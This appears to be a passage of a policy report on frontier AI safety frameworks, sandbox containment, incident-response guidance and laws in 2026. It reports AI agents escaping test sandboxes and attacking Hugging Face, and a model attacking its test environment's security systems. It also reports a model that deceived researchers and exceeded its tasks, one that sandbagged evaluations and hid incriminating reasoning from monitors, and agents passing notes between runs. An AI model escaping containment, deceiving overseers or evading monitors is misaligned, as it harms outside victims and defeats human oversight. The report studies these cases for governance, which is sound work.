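In the limited-access stage, the developer lets more people use the system, usually after checking who they are. OpenAI first offered Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers, and planned to extend them to security professionals through a programme called Daybreak Blue. At this stage, a developer learns how often its safeguards hinder legitimate work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI expected the limits to prevent some legitimate efforts to fix security flaws.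 If people abuse the system, the developer can close their accounts.

General access exposes the model to many more tasks and to people trying to misuse it. OpenAI looks for patterns across accounts, which a check on a single conversation would miss. It can return to an older model, as it did with GPT-4o, but a rival may already have trained a model on the newer one's answers (distillation). Releasing the weights is the last step. The developer can't reverse it, so any retraining tests have to be done before the release.

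A single model can be at several stages at once. When OpenAI released Astra to the public in September, it kept the model's most advanced hacking abilities restricted and was already training later versions.

### How safety frameworks set the next step

A frontier safety framework is supposed to set out in advance how a developer will respond to a bad test result. The developer measures an ability, compares the result with a capability threshold, and then either applies the safeguards for that level or holds the model back.

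OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI may not deploy a model that reaches High until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. At Critical, it must also do this during development, even if it never plans to release the model. For cyberattack, a model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, and build working attacks on them, without human help.
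- It can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from start to finish, given only a general goal.

On 7 August OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. It extended its monitoring to all use of Astra with tools and delayed parts of the model's development and release. By 1 September it had concluded that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release. It released the model to the public on 3 September, less than four weeks after the announcement.

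In tests of ways to trick the model into helping with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But if an attacker made ten independent attempts, each with an 8.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one succeeding would be 1 − 0.915<sup>10</sup>, or about 59%. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI's classifiers and account checks should catch some of those that get past the model. OpenAI must still judge whether the remaining risk from its own product is "sufficiently minimized".

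OpenAI also had to work out much of its response as it went along. A commentary on the current version of its Preparedness Framework, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, noted that the company had not yet specified what it would do about a Critical model. In August, OpenAI said it would revise the framework.

Anthropic takes a less rule-based approach. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is now at version 3.4 and relies on risk reports, with provisions for outside review. It descends from a February rewrite that loosened some of the company's earlier commitments. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, in its version of September 2025, has thresholds that it calls critical capability levels. The three companies treat the risk of cyberattack differently:

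| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | High and Critical levels, with Critical defined by attacks on well-protected systems | No formal cyber threshold as of April 2026 | The model helps enough with high-impact attacks to add harm on a severe scale |
| Safeguards | Before deployment at High, and during development too at Critical | Anthropic judges them in risk reports | Tighter security for the weights, and a documented safety argument before release |
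| Internal deployment | An alignment evaluation can block it, and monitors cover all frontier models in use | Since November 2026, a trial 14-day wait before a new frontier model helps build the next | Review of large-scale internal use, for skill at AI research rather than cyberattack |
| Who decides | Company leaders, on the advice of an internal safety group and under a board committee | The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer | Internal governance bodies |

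OpenAI's threshold is the most specific, so outsiders can argue about whether a model has reached it, though they would still disagree about what counts as "many" systems or a well-protected one. Anthropic's approach lets the company respond to a danger that no threshold describes, but makes it harder for outsiders to show that it has broken its own rule. All three companies make the final decision themselves.

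### Three releases that developers held back

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to offer Claude Mythos Preview to the public because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave the model to selected companies and organisations instead, so that they could repair important software before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic's policy had no formal threshold for cyberattack, so the company made this decision separately from the policy. A volunteer without access who maintains a widely used program would have benefited only if a selected organisation checked that program and reported the flaws.

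Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 also went to a limited group at first, at the US government's request. A limited release can reveal only what its users come across or look for. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a simulation in which a model was given very hard hacking tasks and could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the tasks. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack those systems in 56% of the tests. Early customers had used the model with those safeguards on, before OpenAI built the simulation.

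On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the third model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. The company had planned to launch it in October and expected it to be much better at working without human help. According to *The Wall Street Journal*, as summarised by Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, OpenAI held the model back because it failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks in internal tests.

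OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence so far that a developer will give up a release when its tests go badly, even while competing for customers. OpenAI's loss was limited, since it released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The problem with GPT-6.1 Astra was its behaviour rather than its skill, so a framework that measured only hacking ability would have treated it like GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released weeks earlier.

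### Testing a model before its danger is known

A framework assigns safeguards according to what a model can do, but testers can only find that out by running the model, often with its refusals and filters off. The developer must therefore choose containment for its riskiest tests before it has the results that would justify the choice.

*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports chief scientist Jakub Pachocki's account that the model that escaped in July was running without monitoring because OpenAI had underestimated what it could do. The first model OpenAI rated Critical was Astra, which took no part in the attack, so the models that broke into Hugging Face had never triggered the framework's rule on safeguards during development.

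Part of the difficulty is that a model's ability depends on how people use it. Hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face together, and a test of a single agent could easily miss what such a group can do. Research projects can involve even more agents. OpenAI has had 10,000 work together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics.

A model might also hide its ability. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately do badly in an evaluation without being caught. It was also less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to write down incriminating thoughts. OpenAI designed these tests to provoke evasion, so they reveal little about how often Astra would evade monitors unprompted. In other tests, it respected limits better than its predecessor. Even so, a low score is weaker evidence of safety if the model can fake one.

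The simplest remedy is to assume that a new model is dangerous until tests show otherwise. OpenAI came close to this on 7 August, when it tightened its monitoring because it could not rule out the Critical level. The drawback is that precautions use computing power and delay research, even if the model turns out to be harmless. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses extra computing equal to about 20% of the computing it monitors, and many research jobs had to wait while staff moved them to more secure systems. These burdens fall on the company that takes the precautions, whereas Hugging Face suffered the consequences of OpenAI's underestimate without having had any say in it.

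The amount of computing used in training could serve as an earlier trigger for safeguards. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document that addresses legal requirements, uses computing thresholds. A company knows roughly how much computing a training run will need before it begins, so it could have safeguards ready in time. Computing is only a rough guide to danger, however, because a small model trained heavily on hacking may be better at it than a large general one. A computing threshold would work best as a reason to start with strict containment, which the developer could relax after testing.

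In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI argues that developers should also have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It hopes these documents will eventually become safety cases, which are full arguments from evidence that a risk is acceptable, like those used in aviation. OpenAI admits that safety cases will be hard to make as rigorous for AI, because each new level of ability can bring behaviour that nobody predicted. A safety case for a training run would therefore rest partly on a forecast, but developers would have to write that forecast down, and other people could challenge it before the run went ahead.

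### Risk before the public launch

Many checks come just before a public launch, when employees may already have been using the model for a long time. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), one AI company reported that outside testers had finished their safety tests only after broad internal deployment. Another had completed some of these tests beforehand, including those on cyberattack and on scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims. These answers predate the incidents of 2026, and practice has changed since, at least at OpenAI.

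A few hundred employees are less likely than the general public to ask for help with a crime. But the model can do more harm by itself inside the company, where it may have access to source code and passwords. It may also help write the software that monitors its successor. Cancelling a public launch does not remove these risks unless the company also stops using the model internally.

The *Preparedness Framework* addresses this only in part. According to the commentary on it, a model rated High for cyberattack capability must have protection against malicious users when it is released publicly. For large-scale internal use, the commentary says the framework "probably" requires protection against the model's own misbehaviour. If a careful reader is unsure what the rule requires, the company's staff may also interpret it in different ways.

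Developers have a good reason to keep internal deployment as a separate stage, because it exposes faults to a small group whose work the company can watch. Without it, the public would be the first to encounter them. Rather than drop the stage, developers should check the model before it as thoroughly as they would before a launch. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026), who heads Anthropic, proposes to make part of this compulsory by requiring companies to assess the risks each time they begin training a new frontier model or deploying it internally.

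### Should a new model have to wait before it helps build the next?

Amodei also wants AI companies to wait before using some new models internally to help build better ones. Companies already use their models this way, and if a model could eventually do all of that work, each generation might produce the next faster than people could check it. Under the proposal, a frontier model much more capable than earlier ones could not help improve future models for an initial period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend. Anthropic has begun a voluntary trial with a 14-day wait.

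In Anthropic's trial, the wait applies only to work that makes future models more capable. Employees can still use the new model for other work. By itself, the wait would therefore not have helped prevent the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during a test. It is meant to give people time to find problems in a model before those problems can affect its successor.

It is less clear how much time this would gain. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls a 14-day wait far too short and assumes, for the sake of argument, that there will be six more generations of models. If each wait delayed the whole project by its full length, six waits would add 84 days at 14 days each, or about a year at 60 days each.

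The true delay would probably be shorter, because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock (2026) account for this in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimating that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Amodei had hoped that slowing down might gain a year or two.

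Lifland (2026) reaches a similar result in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. Lifland, who writes for the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, expects that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Both estimates come from the same group's model of AI progress, so their agreement adds less support than it seems to, and Lifland stresses that they are very uncertain. Lifland still supports the idea and wants a longer wait.

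Others reject the plan altogether. David Sacks, a White House adviser, calls it regulatory capture, meaning that companies shape regulation to serve their own interests (AIAIAI.FYI, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits*, 2026). In September he had told CBS News that fears about AI were "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). He would rather rely on product liability, which makes companies pay for harm their products cause, than on official approval (Constantin, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, 2026).

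The charge of regulatory capture is more convincing for some parts of Amodei's plan than for others. Compulsory audits and resident evaluators would take up a larger share of a small company's budget than of Anthropic's. The waiting period would mainly hold back whichever company had the strongest model, often Anthropic itself, while its rivals caught up. Anthropic could still gain if it helped define "significantly greater capabilities", since that definition would determine who has to wait.

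Liability would give developers a reason to be careful without anyone having to define that phrase. But it works only after someone has suffered harm and can prove who caused it. Hugging Face did not know whose agents had broken in until OpenAI told it, and the model mainly responsible was a research model OpenAI had never sold as a product.

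## What do existing standards and official guidance cover?

A court deciding whether a developer had been careless with an agent would want to know what careful developers do. The most detailed official accounts of careful practice date from October and November 2026, after the summer's incidents, and all of them are guidance. The main technical standards for AI are older and deal with company management or general cyber security, and they do not set a test that a sandbox must pass before a capable agent runs in it.

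### The ten US practices

The American document that comes closest to covering containment is NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). It is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. In *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*, Hale (2026) notes that the guidance especially concerns models that developers have not yet deployed and models with reduced safeguards. The models that attacked Hugging Face fit that description.

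The ten practices follow an incident through five stages:

| Stage | What the organisation should do |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Build technical controls. 2. Get staff and procedures ready to respond. |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity. 4. Check and secure the monitors. |
| Respond | 5. Collect, keep and analyse evidence. 6. Limit the unwanted activity and shut it down. |
| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before agents resume work. |
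| Report | 8. Coordinate with the people affected. 9. Notify the government. 10. Share information publicly. |

Practice 1 contains the advice on isolation. The agencies recommend least privilege, a strict allowlist and single-use infrastructure, meaning machines and services that the operator discards after a job. Agents should be able to communicate with one another only through intended channels. Operators should also look for places where an agent could leave something that outlasts its run, and for any way it could copy a model's weights or run a model unmonitored.

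Following this advice would have prevented the message board in the OpenAI case, because each agent would have had its own temporary package service. A single agent might still have found the flaw. But the agencies recommend single-use infrastructure only "where possible", and a company could decide that a separate service for each of 1,200 agents is not possible.

The agencies also want operators to have both people and AI systems attack their controls before relying on them. AI attackers should take part only where they could not harm critical systems by going too far. This limit is sensible because an AI attacker may escape, but it means the controls nearest to critical systems get the least testing of this kind. The agencies list this problem among their areas for future work.

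CyberScoop interprets the guidance as a warning against relying solely on AI systems to monitor and restrain other AI systems. Chris Painter, METR's president, told Congress in October that frontier companies do almost exactly that in their test environments, because they have far more data than people can read. Following the guidance would therefore require companies to hire many more reviewers or find a way to choose the small part of the data that people should see.

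Practice 2 includes drills, severity scores and a channel for outsiders to report incidents. The channel helps only if the victim knows which developer to contact, but Hugging Face could not tell which developer that was.

### What counts as a control incident

The agencies define a control incident as one in which agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. Those safeguards may be explicit or implicit, but must be meant to set the scope of the task or ensure human oversight. An event can qualify even if it harms nobody outside the company. A near-miss is an event that did not become a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so.

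The word "implicit" matters for the cases of 2026 because it would make AISI's case a control incident. Its agents broke no technical barrier, but they went beyond the scope of their task. The agencies also give the example of an agent that exploits a misconfiguration caused by human error, so a company in Irregular's position could not leave an incident out of its records just because an engineer had left the connection open.

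The near-miss category might have been even more useful. If someone at OpenAI had recorded the failed attempt to get online in May as a near-miss, along with the notes agents then began to leave, the leaders of July's security response would have had a record of the message board.

Each organisation sets its own criteria for what counts as "significant", so two developers could classify the same action differently. If one company reported five control incidents in a year and another reported fifty, outsiders could not tell whether the second had weaker containment or a broader definition.

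### What should happen before work resumes

Under Practice 7, operators should verify and strengthen containment before agents run again. According to CyberScoop, the guidance also calls for executives to be personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project, once they know the risks.

Strengthening a barrier is easier than verifying that it works. When OpenAI resumed its cyber tests in July after repairing the flaws it knew about, agents got back onto the internet a day later. To prevent this, a rule would have to specify who checks the repaired barrier, how capable the test attacker must be, and how long the barrier must hold.

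AISI's restart was more open. In August it announced the changes it would make before resuming its riskiest tests, and on 1 October it reported that it had made them with help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. Publishing the conditions beforehand let outsiders compare the result with what AISI had promised. But AISI itself decided whether it had met those conditions, and it described the work as only a first phase.

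### Australia's guide to test environments

Three days after OpenAI's disclosure, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, published a notice about the opportunities and risks of agents like those in the Hugging Face incident. The agency's *Securing AI testing environments*, published on 12 November, gives fuller advice.

The guide covers how to design a safe environment for a test, whereas the American practices are organised around incidents. It applies to higher-risk tests of hacking ability, in which an agent can run code, use tools, hold credentials or reach a network, or in which testers have reduced the model's safeguards. Its main readers are the senior leaders who authorise such tests. They may work at AI developers or at organisations testing an agent for use in their own cyber defence, such as a bank trying out an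 agent that looks for security flaws.

The directorate recommends starting with threat modelling, or working out in advance how the agent could misuse its tools, permissions or network access. It also advises testers to use credentials that expire quickly and can be revoked at once, and to rehearse an emergency shutdown. A rehearsal could have exposed the kind of delay OpenAI had in stopping work after the September escape.

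The guide also warns against relying only on prompts or on safeguards built into the model. OpenAI's results suggest that good instructions can make an agent much less likely to test a barrier, but the barrier still has to hold when the agent ignores them.

The guide does not cover production environments, where agents do an organisation's everyday work. For those, it refers readers to *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which six government cyber agencies issued in May 2026 and which addresses cyber security risks in the design, development, deployment and operation of agents. A company could therefore follow the Australian guide when testing an agent but have only the more general advice once employees began using it. Some of the unintended actions that Anthropic disclosed in October happened during such internal use.

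The guide also uses "harness" more broadly than software developers usually do, to include the controls, monitoring, workflows and supporting infrastructure around a test. If a contract required a tester to "secure the harness", the two sides could disagree about whether that included the network.

### Britain's plan for best practice

The UK plans to develop a standard but does not have one yet. On 22 September 2026, the Prime Minister committed the country to working towards principles and standards for developing the most capable AI systems securely and with appropriate transparency. On 12 October, AISI set out its view of the technical practices that developers most urgently need. It wants to develop these practices with companies and other governments' technical bodies so that they can later inform formal standards.

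A voluntary British code on AI has become a formal standard before. In January 2025 the government published a code of practice on the cyber security of AI. The European standards body ETSI turned it into a technical specification that spring and into a European Standard, EN 304 223, about a year after the code was published. A containment standard may take longer, because much of the 2025 code applied decades-old security methods, while developers are still finding out which barriers their newest agents can get through.

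*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) describes AISI as highly effective and credits its tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models were released. It also points out that AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models and depends on their goodwill. That may make it harder for AISI to propose a requirement that a leading developer strongly dislikes. But developers may also be more open about their failures with a cooperative partner than with a regulator.

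The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced the first best-practice document on evaluating AI from an international network of ten members, including the UK, the US, the EU, Japan and Kenya. Agreement on evaluation would help with containment, because testers need comparable measurements of an agent's ability before they can agree on how strong its sandbox should be.

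### The US standards centre and its work on agents

The American member of that network, NIST's US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. By October 2026 it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Documents from as late as July 2026 use the name CAISI.

The centre's latest name could mislead readers about what its documents cover, because American government documents use "SI" even for a coding agent that a small company rents by the month.

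In February 2026 the centre started an initiative to produce standards for AI agents. It supports industry-led standards, openly developed protocols that let agents work together, and research on agents' security and identity. The initiative itself contains no requirements.

NIST's control overlays should be more specific. A control is a safeguard, such as removing unused accounts. An overlay selects controls from NIST's long catalogue and adapts them to one kind of system. Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines* reported in May that NIST planned to issue a draft overlay for agents in late summer or early autumn and finish its AI overlays by 2027. Victoria Pillitteri, who manages the NIST group responsible, said NIST would issue the drafts one after another so that each could benefit from the last. She acknowledged that NIST's standards can't keep pace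 with a technology like AI.

Outside auditors could use the overlays to check controls one by one, but the overlays focus on cyber threats that target AI systems. So does a NIST (2026) draft, released on 9 November and open for comment until 18 December, which defines terms for attacks on AI agents and defences against them. A company could protect its agent perfectly against outside attackers and still have no barrier between the agent and somebody else's server.

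NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) describes a report that covers attacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. More than 400 people attended the workshop on 14 May, two months before the attack on Hugging Face. Later work includes updating NIST's general guidelines on responding to cyber incidents and clarifying what developers, deployers and users are each responsible for. Those responsibilities would matter a great deal if an agent built by one company escaped from another company's test environment, as happened at Irregular, and one of them had to notify the victim.

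### Industry reports and formal standards

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. Its *Publications* include a brief on incident reporting and response, dated 12 May 2026, and one on security practices for AI agents, dated 3 June 2026.

Four of the Forum's six members later disclosed escapes. Some of these escapes happened before the briefs came out and others only weeks after, so they are a poor test of the advice. But they show that a company's membership in a body that publishes good practice is weak evidence that the company follows it.

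Individual companies are also writing advice. OpenAI has published early guidelines for safety cases in frontier training, and is working on a framework to codify them. The guidelines cover technical safeguards, operations and investigations of misalignment. Irregular has promised a white paper. Such documents can supply the technical detail that official guidance lacks, but they become standards only if other organisations agree to them and somebody can check compliance.

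Two formal standards already apply to AI more generally. ETSI EN 304 223 sets baseline cyber security requirements for AI models and systems, from design to retirement. It requires dedicated environments for developing and tuning models, with technical controls to keep them separate and enforce least privilege. Meeting this requirement would support a developer's claim that it keeps its training systems apart from the rest of the company, but it would not show how well the separation holds against an agent working inside those environments.

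ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, covers how an organisation manages AI. An outside auditor can certify a company under this standard, and customers may ask for the certificate before they buy.

None of the documents compared below is binding by itself, though some laws and the EU's code of practice have more force.

| Issuer and document | Systems covered | Does it specify isolation? | Does it cover unreleased models? | Can an outsider test compliance? | Does it bind anyone? |
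|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, NSA and CISA, ten practices | Highly capable agents in training and evaluation | In outline, with an allowlist, a monitored gateway and single-use machines | Yes, especially | Partly, since operators judge what is "possible" or "significant" | No |
| Australian Signals Directorate, test environments | Models and agents in higher-risk cyber tests | Yes, as advice on designing the environment | Yes, when they undergo such tests | Partly, for example by timing a shutdown | No |
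| AISI, October plan | Frontier models, including during development | Not as a requirement | Yes | Not yet | No |
| NIST, planned overlay for agents | AI agents | Depends on the final text | Depends on the final text | Probably, control by control | No, unless a contract or rule adopts it |
| Six agencies, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* | Agents from design to operation | Within broader security advice | Yes, during development | It is advice, with no certificate | No |
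| ETSI EN 304 223 | AI models and systems | Partly, through separate development environments | Yes, during development | Partly | No, unless a contract or law adopts it |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI | No | Yes, if the certificate's scope includes development | Yes, but the audit is of the management system | No, unless a contract or law adopts it |

### Management-system and performance standards

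ISO/IEC 42001 is a management-system standard, which sets requirements for how an organisation runs itself. The organisation must have a policy, people with defined responsibilities, a way to assess risks, internal audits and a procedure for correcting problems. A performance standard, by contrast, sets a result that a product must achieve in a defined test.

Burglary ratings for safes are an example of the second kind. To earn a common American rating, a safe has to resist skilled attackers with specified tools for 30 minutes of working time. A management-system audit of the same manufacturer might find clear responsibilities, good records and prompt handling of complaints without anyone testing whether the safe resists attack.

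Suppose the company that makes the coding agent wants a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001. It decides which parts of its business the certificate will cover, assesses the agent's risks and chooses controls. One control might require an engineer to review the sandbox's gateway every three months and report faults to a named manager. The auditor interviews staff and samples records. If the engineer has done the reviews and the manager has dealt with the reported faults, the company can pass.

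The gateway may still have a flaw that the engineer missed. The company may have considered a known weakness and accepted it. The certificate may not cover the team that tests unreleased models. None of this would make the certificate false, because it certifies how the company manages AI, not that an agent cannot get out.

Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had been certified under ISO/IEC 42001. In 2026, during tests run by Irregular, an outside company, Anthropic's models reached real companies through a connection that should have been closed. Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about one setting in Irregular's test environment. Even a good audit of Anthropic's management could easily have missed this, but someone who tried to open a website from inside the sandbox would have found the open connection in seconds.

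Singh and colleagues list six kinds of assumption that connect a sandbox test to a claim about real use: fidelity, coverage, observability, containment, transfer and governance. A management-system certificate is mainly evidence about governance. By their rule, a claim is only as strong as its weakest necessary evidence, so excellent governance cannot make up for untested containment.

Management-system standards are still useful, because several failures in 2026 were management failures. OpenAI's staff let a run continue after the alert of 27 June, and news of the message board never reached the people who later needed it. Clear rules on who can stop a run and who must be told about a near-miss might have fixed these problems, neither of which a performance test of the sandbox would have fixed.

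### What a performance standard for sandboxes would have to specify

Some parts of the existing guidance would be easy to turn into tests:

| Advice | A test that an outsider could run |
|---|---|
| Limit network access | Try to reach a set of forbidden addresses from inside the sandbox. Every attempt must fail. |
| Use credentials that somebody can revoke quickly | Revoke one during a run and measure how long it keeps working. |
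| Be ready to shut the agent down | Give the order without warning and time how long the agent continues. |
| Keep agents from communicating with one another | Leave a message in each shared service during one run and look for it in the next. |

Testing whether a capable agent can break out is much harder. Safe makers can expect drills to change little from year to year, but next year's models will be better at hacking and may also be more willing to try. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* reports that in simulations GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (attacks through software the target relies on) more often than OpenAI's earlier models did. A rating would therefore need to name the attacking model and its computing budget, and to expire when a much stronger model appeared.

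The standard would also have to define what counts as a failure. In April 2026 AISI described putting an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and worked out a timeline of some of AISI's research. It learned all of this without escaping, so the sandbox would pass under a standard that counted only escapes as failures. But an agent that knows who is testing it may behave differently in the test.

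The rules must also stop companies from repeating a test until they pass. If a sandbox fails once in 1,000 runs on average, and the standard requires 1,000 runs without a failure, the sandbox has a 37% chance of passing one trial. If the company can try three times and report only the best result, the chance of a pass rises to 75%. An outside tester could prevent this by registering every trial in advance and publishing all the results.

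Even a strict test would cover only the set-up tested. If an engineer added an address to the allowlist the following week, the rating would no longer describe the sandbox in use. A performance standard would therefore need a management rule requiring a new test after any change to the barrier.

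## What do laws require, and why do they differ?

None of the main AI laws requires a sandbox test. Most require developers to assess risks and report incidents, but let them choose which barriers to use.

| Jurisdiction | Which models are covered? | Does a duty begin before release? | Is a containment measure specified? | Who can enforce it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, AI Act | General-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Disputed for models still in testing | Not in the Act, but a code of practice lists sandboxes | The European Commission's AI Office |
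| California, SB 53 | Models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations | Yes, for reports on the risks of internal use | No | The state's attorney general |
| New York, RAISE Act | Largely as in California | Largely as in California, from January 2027 | No | The state's attorney general |
| US federal government | Models above a classified threshold of hacking ability | Developers may volunteer early access | None made public | Nobody, although the Commerce Department can use export controls |
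| China, Interim Measures | Generative AI services offered to the public in China | Yes, before some public launches, but not for in-house research | No | The Cyberspace Administration and other ministries |
| UK | No general AI statute | No | No | Existing regulators, each in its own field |

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act has extra duties for general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning models capable enough to cause large-scale harm across the EU. It presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The European Commission can add other models, and it says that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive, so a smaller model that works well as an agent could also be covered.

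The developer of such a model must evaluate it, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware from cyberattack. The Act does not mention sandboxes. The code of practice for general-purpose models, which the Commission published in July 2025, gives more detail. Signing it is voluntary, and the Act binds companies either way, but signatories can use the code to show that they comply. OpenAI and Anthropic signed, while Meta refused when the code came out.

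The code's chapter on safety and security lists staged access as one possible safeguard. An appendix lists sandboxes, such as virtual machines, among the measures against insider threats, which include a model copying out its own weights. Signatories may use other measures that achieve the same objective. But a barrier designed to keep weights in may not protect outsiders. A cap on outgoing data, for example, can keep hundreds of gigabytes of weights inside a company while letting through the few kilobytes an agent needs to attack a stranger's server.

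Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and fine a company up to 3% of its global turnover. It can also have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled from the EU market. It has few people for this work. The Next Web reported that the enforcement unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect, and Agence Europe reported that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety.

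The office sent its first requests for information to more than 30 developers in August. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the requests to the most advanced developers ask whether their models run in environments they cannot break out of. OpenAI and Anthropic had already provided documents voluntarily, but the office found those documents insufficient. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the office was still assessing the two companies' replies on 6 December. Formal investigations could open in December or January.

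### Does the research exemption cover test environments?

An investigation would have to settle whether the Act applies to tests. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the market or into service. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used for research before they reach the market. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, concludes that the Act has a structural gap for unreleased models.

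Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises Euronews interviews with people who disagree about whether the EU AI Act applies to escaped models. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, said the Act clearly does not apply to development and testing. He called it "a bit of a stretch" to say that a company had put an escaped agent into service. An unnamed Commission official agreed that the office would not enforce the Act during testing, but argued that it can do so once an escaped model affects the EU market. The official gave the example of the attack on Hugging Face, which has customers in the EU.

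The Commission goes further in public. It told Tech Policy Press that developers' duties last from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). It also acknowledged that OpenAI had failed to report an escape in May, in which its models interacted with RubyGems, a public package registry. If the Act required that report, it must apply to at least some events during testing.

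Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, argues that the Act starts to apply when a developer deploys a system internally. The Act would then cover an agent working for the company's own staff, but not a test run before that deployment.

The exemption is weakest for models already on sale. OpenAI sells a version of GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the attack on Hugging Face. If that version was on the EU market in July, OpenAI can hardly call the test pre-market research on that model. But OpenAI attributes most of the attack to a research model it had never sold, and for that model Scannell's reading fits the text better. The exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions". That probably doesn't help the Commission much, because the Act defines such testing as trying out a system for its intended purpose, and nobody intended the agents to attack Hugging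 Face.

The unnamed official's reading would also make the law apply too late to prevent a first escape. According to Bot Mutiny, the Commission compares the incidents to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Laboratory safety rules, however, apply before any virus gets out. Under the official's reading, a developer could run a dangerous test in a weak sandbox without breaking the Act, as long as nothing escaped.

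Even where the Act applies, a recall may achieve little. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told Soares that a company can say it has shut down the recalled model and is using another. Pandit wants regulators to clarify which safeguards they could require, such as restricting internet access until a developer has fixed its safety problems. Such a restriction would be a containment rule, and the AI Office may not need a new law to propose it.

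### State laws in America

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the best known of the American state laws. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024. SB 53 lost some of its safety and liability provisions after lobbying by technology companies, according to *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025).

California's SB 53 places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. They must also send that office summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, so part of the law applies before a model is released.

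The developer decides what its framework promises, and the state can penalise it for breaking those promises. In September the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its promises. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, and had not done so. A company that had promised less could not have faced this accusation, so the law gives developers a reason to keep their promises vague. California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, while the EU's maximum fine for a company with yearly sales of $40 billion would be $1.2 billion.

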